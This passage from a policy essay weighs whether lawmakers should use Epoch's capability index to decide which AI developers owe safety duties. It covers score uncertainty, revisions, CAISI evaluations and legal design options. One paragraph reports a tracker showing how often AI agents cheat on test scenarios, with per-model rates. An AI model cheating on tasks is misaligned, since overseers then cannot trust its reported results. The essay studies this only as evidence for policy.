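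A legislator could deal with this by specifying which end of the interval counts. A model like Fable 5 would be covered from a score of about 172 if the upper end triggers the duties, or about 178 if the lower end does, a difference equivalent to half a year of progress. Intervals are wide when a model has few test results. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, scored 135.2 in its December 2024 version, but the lower end of its interval was nearly 11 points lower. Under a lower-end rule, a model with that much uncertainty would not trigger the duties until it scored 186, so a developer could delay them by making its model hard to test. An upper-end rule would encourage testing, because more results usually narrow the interval, which helps a developer whose model really is below the threshold.

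Neither version covers a model that has no score. Epoch needs at least four usable results to score a model, so the law would need a default for models that outsiders haven't tested.

### When the score changes later

Epoch refits the whole index when new results arrive, and recent models have moved by two or three points. Lee gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, and its score was 166 by the October 23 issue of *The Epoch Brief*. If a rule set the threshold at 174, a three-point revision like GPT-6 Astra's would take a model from 173 to 176, and its developer would owe a report on a product that hadn't changed. A revision could also remove a duty. Anthropic would have been covered in November and then exempt, possibly in the middle of an audit, when Epoch lowered the best model's score to 173.

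The law could fix the date of the score that counts, much as Britain's graduate visa uses the university list for the year of the applicant's degree. Developers would then know whether the rule applied to them. But the first score after a release is usually the least reliable because it comes from the fewest tests. A score taken six months later would be more reliable, but by then the frontier would have moved another seven points and the model might no longer be a concern.

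The rule would also have to name the index precisely. Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI gives Fable 5.2 a score of 179.4, so if the rule referred only to "a recognised capability index", the company could choose between a score above the threshold and one below it.

### A proposal for duties at 205 points

*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, November 19, 2026) proposes a trigger of this kind. It calls on AI companies to commit a quarter of their computing power to safety by the time models score 205 on the ECI, or on governments to press them to do so. The share would rise as models improved.

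The 25% comes from nuclear power, where safety often takes 20% to 30% of a plant's capital cost. The 205 seems to come from a comparison of disasters. ptd puts the damage from Chernobyl at $700 billion and the damage from the worst AI attack so far, a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, at $3 billion to $6 billion. The strongest public model at the time of the hack scored 169. ptd then assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points:

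increase in danger from 169 to 205 = 2^((205 − 169) / 5) ≈ 147

Multiplying the hack's damage by 147 gives $440 billion to $880 billion, which is about the scale of Chernobyl.

ptd describes the assumption as heavily simplified and inaccurate, and the result depends on it almost entirely. If danger doubled every 4 points instead, the same reasoning would put the line at 198. If it doubled every 6 points, the line would be at 212. At the current trend, those two lines are a year apart. The 5-point figure comes from Epoch's observation that, when the index launched, 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon. A model that can work on a task for twice as long may be more dangerous, but nothing shows that it is twice as dangerous.

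A threshold this high on the scale is also more sensitive to recalibration. It is 75 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the lower of Epoch's two anchors. If new data widened the gap between the anchors by 5%, a model at 205 would drop to about 201, and the duties would take effect three months later.

A trigger at 205 points would also come very late, as ptd admits. ptd cites a forecast that AI able to outperform top human experts will arrive at about 210 points, and at 14 points a year, companies would pass 205 only four months before that. ptd also admits that other plans, such as the one from Lifland and colleagues, ask for far more. The argument for 205 is that companies might agree to it, and that a modest commitment with a definite trigger would set a precedent for stricter ones. That is a reasonable political argument, but it applies equally well to a calendar date, which nobody has to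 estimate.

### Whether a capable model is a dangerous one

Legislators presumably care about the score because they expect more capable models to be more dangerous. That expectation broadly holds over several years of progress, but it is much less reliable among models released in the same year.

The best public evidence comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares a Chinese open-weight model with leading American ones on general and hacking tests. One of the hacking tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack.

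| | Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) | Browser exploits (ExploitBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 92.9% | 65.6% | 57.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.5% | 70.5% | 40.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.9% | 48.4% | 38.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 91.4% | 39.3% | 21.4% |

GLM-5.2 scores within two points of Mythos Preview on the science questions, but Mythos Preview scores nearly three times as high on browser exploits. Even hacking involves more than one ability, since GPT-5.5 does better than Mythos Preview on the puzzles and much worse on the exploits.

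A broader composite does better than one science test. CAISI found GLM-5.2's overall capability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, only about two months later. The gap was similar for Mythos Preview. In a June 2026 review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch found that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. On Anthropic's general index, it was about five months ahead. A general score would have flagged the model, but a regulator couldn't have learned from it that exploits were the problem.

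A regulator concerned with hacking could use a narrower index. Epoch AI publishes a separate Cyber ECI, which includes hacking tests that aren't in the main index and can cover models with too few results for a general score.

A capability index also does not measure how a model tends to behave. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which records how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%. According to Hong, these two models have the highest ECI scores. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Earlier models from those two families, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, scored about 154 on the ECI. An ECI threshold near the frontier would therefore cover the two models with low cheating rates and probably miss the two that cheated most.

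A law that imposed duties only for models at the top of the index would ignore cheating on test scenarios, a kind of misbehaviour that varies almost eighty-fold between models. This doesn't mean that the weaker models are the greater threat. Cheating on a test scenario is very different from causing a disaster, and a weak model that cheats can do less harm than a strong one.

The index also doesn't reflect who can get hold of a model, so a model anyone can download and one that runs only on its developer's servers could have the same ECI score. GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's ten exploit tasks, and because it can be downloaded, anyone with some skill can remove whatever safeguards it has. A company that runs its model on its own servers can at least watch for misuse and cut off a user.

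### Using the score to decide whom to examine

Supporters of an index can reasonably reply that a general score doesn't have to measure danger if it is only used to decide which models get a closer look. Specialists would then test those models for hacking, biology and deception, and the serious duties would depend on the results. If the score flagged a harmless model by mistake, its developer would lose some time and have some extra paperwork.

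The rule's threshold would have to be well below the level that causes concern, because a model can be more capable in one field than its general score indicates. In Epoch's breakdown, GPT-6 Astra's mathematics score was 4 points above its general score, and Fable 5.1's software score was 3 points above. If hacking or biology scores deviate by similar amounts, a threshold 10 points below the level of concern would miss very little.

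But a 10-point margin would cover many more models than a 3-point one. In the September data, four models released by the end of July, from two companies, were within 3 points of the leader, and 26 models from eight companies were within 10. GLM-5.2, at 152.0, would still have missed the 10-point cutoff by half a point, even though it matched the hacking ability of Opus 4.6, which was well above the cutoff. To cover GLM-5.2, the rule would have needed a slightly lower cutoff or to use the cyber score as well.

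Examining 26 models properly would be a lot of work. When CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3, they ran only a selection of hacking tests because of complications with hosting it. A regulator could save effort by examining only the strongest model in each family and accepting tests that another government had already run.

A general screen would also miss specialised models. A system trained mainly on biology, for example, might never reach the threshold. The law would need another way to cover such a system, based on its subject or its results in that field. With that addition, screening is a much better use of an index than an automatic trigger, because the score alone would not determine whether the rule applies.

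### A scale without a natural unit

A more fundamental objection is that capability has no real unit. Finishing places in a race give the order of the runners, but the runner in second place might be a tenth of a second behind or ten minutes behind. Benchmark results may likewise show that one model is better than another without showing how much better.

The ECI's points look equal in size only because Epoch's formula uses an S-shaped curve called the logistic. On that curve, a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark represents the same gain in capability as a rise from 95.3% to 98.2%. Statisticians often use another S-shaped curve, based on the normal distribution, on which the second gain is only about 69% as large as the first. Both curves can fit the data reasonably well, so the size of a point depends partly on convention. Benchmark makers also affect it, because they design new tests to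 separate the models available at the time.

This matters less for a fixed line, such as 175, which works as long as models are in the right order and the line stays where it is. The step from 165 to 170 doesn't have to equal the step from 170 to 175. A legislator could even do without the number and cover any model that is probably more capable than a named reference model, such as Claude Fable 5.2. The Bayesian method that Barry describes already gives that probability. If Epoch later stretched or shifted the scale, both models' scores would move together. The weakness of this design is that somebody has to keep the reference model running and test it on each new benchmark, long after its developer would have retired it.

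The objection is much stronger against rules that depend on the distance between scores, such as a limit on how fast capability may grow, or ptd's proposal, which treats every 5 points as a doubling.

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) gives some idea of how unstable the distances can be. Costa compiled a record of 62 AI systems and 12 benchmark versions and concluded that it could not support dated forecasts without strong assumptions. One test compares two versions of METR's time horizon on the seven models that have both. Each doubling under the old version corresponds to about 1.2 doublings under the new one. If a law had allowed companies to quadruple their models' time horizon each year, a company exactly at that limit under the old version would have exceeded it under the new one, with an increase of about 5.3-fold.

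Costa also compared six models on the knowledge test MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The gaps between the models were about the same size on both tests when measured on the logistic scale, but about 1.3 times as large on MMLU-Pro when measured in percentage points. Six or seven models are too few for firm conclusions, and Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% change in scale would take 23 to 31 shared models.

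He proposes using a portfolio of measures, including efficiency, reliability, safety tests and field studies of real work, rather than replacing one overall score with another. This suits forecasting well, and it would suit an official who has to write a reasoned decision. It is harder to turn into an automatic trigger, because the measures will sometimes disagree. The portfolio may also be less diverse than it looks. In Costa's record, 52 of the 71 substantive measurements came from a single METR programme, so errors in METR's method could affect most of the evidence.

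Returning to training compute would not solve the problem for outsiders either. Costa's record has no estimate of training compute for any closed model it includes from 2026.

### A composite from a government laboratory

CAISI has already built a composite index, though it doesn't use it to impose duties. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, on nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI (2026) combined the results with a simpler relative of Epoch's method:

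probability of solving a task = 1 / (1 + exp(−(capability − difficulty)))

Epoch gives each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, while CAISI gives each task a difficulty and assumes the same slope for all tasks. CAISI also sets weights by hand, which Epoch avoids. The five fields count equally, as do the benchmarks within each field. Without those weights, 285 hacking puzzles would have far more influence than 30 competition math problems.

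CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance and kept two of them away from developers as far as it could. One is a partly private version of the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. The other is PortBench, an unpublished benchmark that CAISI wrote to test whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language.

| | Score | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 | ± 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 999 | ± 27 |
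| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 | ± 28 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 | ± 46 |

On this scale, an extra 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task. If V4 has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. CAISI concluded that V4 was level with GPT-5 and about eight months behind the American frontier. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report made V4 look only about two months behind.

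Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, objected that three benchmarks explain the large gap. V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 percentage points on the hacking puzzles, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, but by 7 or less on the other six tests. CAISI's weighting strengthens the objection, because those three tests made up half the total. The hacking puzzles and ARC-AGI-2 each counted for a fifth, since each was the only test in its field, and PortBench counted for a tenth. CAISI also ran V4 on only some of the hacking puzzles and estimated the rest statistically, which is a weak basis for a fifth of the total.

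Still, the tests V4 did worst on included those that DeepSeek could not have trained on, and held-out tests are meant to find such weaknesses. Both models scored 90% or more on four of the other six tests, so those four were too easy to show much difference.

Brand and Lambert point out that the ECI has shown a gap of three to seven months between open and closed models. That is compatible with CAISI's result because V4 wasn't the best open model on the ECI. In Epoch's September data, V4 scored 149.2, just below the 150.0 of GPT-5, which was about eight and a half months older. Kimi K2.6, an open model released the same week as V4, scored 151.0. The two indices therefore give fairly similar results for V4, despite using different tests and weights. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose suggest a smaller lag than the company itself admits. Its technical paper puts the lag at three to six months, according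 to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

Brand and Lambert also criticize both CAISI and Epoch for testing coding with simple standard tools and a limited budget, when customers use products such as Claude Code, which get more out of the same model. Brand thinks better tests would show open models closer to the frontier, while Lambert thinks they would show a wider gap.

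A government laboratory has much better access to models than a private index maker. For its report on GLM-5.2, CAISI tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their outer safeguards switched off, so refusals did not hide what the models could do. A regulator needs that information, and Epoch can't get it from the public version of a product.

Even an official index can change, however. CAISI's report on V4 covered five fields. Ten weeks later, its report on GLM-5.2 covered four, dropping abstract reasoning, and added ExploitBench to the hacking tests. These changes may well be improvements, but if a rule had set a threshold on the index, they would have changed who was above it.

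The laboratory also depends on the politics of the day. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in June 2025, and appears as "CAISSI" in recent notices from NIST. Every model evaluation it has announced there under its newer names concerns a Chinese developer. CAISI also publishes scores for American models as a comparison, and nothing suggests that it has altered any. But it has not yet faced a case in which its score would hurt a leading American company that the government wants to succeed.

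### Where the law already leaves room

The European Union could use an index without passing a new law. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it is above the compute threshold, but the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Annex XIII lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, its training data, its number of users, and benchmarks and evaluations of its capabilities. An ECI score could be part of that evidence. The Commission would still have to explain its decision, and the developer could contest it.

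California leaves less room for an index. In its yearly review of SB 53's definitions, the state's Department of Technology can recommend an index, but only the legislature can adopt one. One factor the department has to consider is whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, and an index would do badly on it. In November 2026, Epoch's trend could predict the best model's score only to within about 5 points either way, and a developer planning a new model would face similar uncertainty. An index does better on outside verification, at least for released models.

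*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, lists which companies the law should cover among the early choices that will shape it for years. It describes the law's main purpose as producing evidence about AI risks for later policy. A few wrong classifications are tolerable for that purpose, because even an unnecessary safety report contains information. A wrong classification would be a serious mistake if it led to a product being banned unnecessarily.

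In the US Congress, the draft SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the news site Transformer. Of the three laws, this one would ask the most of an index, because it would need to measure the distance between two models, each with its own error. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the difference is:

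√(1.95² + 1.95²) ≈ 2.8 points

Suppose the limit is 10 points a year and a company's best model has improved by exactly 10. The measured gain could easily be anywhere from 5.5 to 14.5 points. The real range may be narrower, because Epoch fits the scores together and some errors cancel out, or wider, because this estimate leaves out any change in the benchmarks during the year. A regulator could enforce such a limit only against companies that exceeded it by a wide margin.

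### How to write the rule

The simplest rule would name a private index, such as Epoch's, and adopt whatever score its maker publishes. This would cost the government almost nothing and keep the measure up to date, because Epoch adds harder tests as old ones become too easy. But Epoch would change the law whenever it revised its method, with no duty to hear objections first. It could also stop publishing the index or run out of money. In the United States, the rule would also invite a constitutional challenge, because the Constitution limits how far Congress can hand regulatory decisions to private bodies.

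Legislators could avoid this by freezing a public version of the method, including its benchmarks, code and anchors. Companies could then calculate their own scores, and nobody could quietly change where the threshold falls. But a frozen index would become worse at distinguishing between models as they improved. By Epoch's formula, a model at 175 would score 99.8% on ARC-AGI, and a model at 180 would score 99.9%. Even on WeirdML, which has a gentler slope, the same two models would differ by less than 3 percentage points. Developers would also have years to train on the questions.

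The regulator could update the frozen method from time to time, as examination boards do when they replace an old paper. It would test the same group of models on the old and new versions, then move the threshold so that, as far as possible, the same models stayed above it. Costa's estimate of 23 to 31 shared models suggests how many it would need to test. With fewer, a 10% stretch in the scale could go unnoticed. For a threshold 45 points above the lower anchor, that would be an error of 4.5 points, or nearly four months of progress.

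The other approach is to treat the score as evidence. An official would consider the ECI alongside hacking and biology tests, compute, safeguards and the number of users, then decide whether the duties apply and publish the reasons. Epoch could revise its index without immediately changing anyone's legal position, and a developer would gain very little by staying one point under an informal threshold. The official could also act on a model such as GLM-5.2, which has a middling general score but strong hacking ability and weights that anyone can download.

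American financial regulators had mixed results when they replaced credit ratings with judgement, because capital rules need a number, which judgement doesn't supply. Most duties in AI law, such as publishing a report or admitting auditors, either apply to a developer or don't, so an official can decide without a formula.

Discretion also carries risks, because officials can favour a national champion, give in to lobbying or take too long. If an inquiry lasted five months, the frontier would move about 6 points, and the developer might already have replaced the model in question. A workable law would therefore set a deadline for the decision and, until then, impose temporary duties on developers of high-scoring models, such as giving evaluators access. A developer that disputed the score could argue its case while the tests went ahead.
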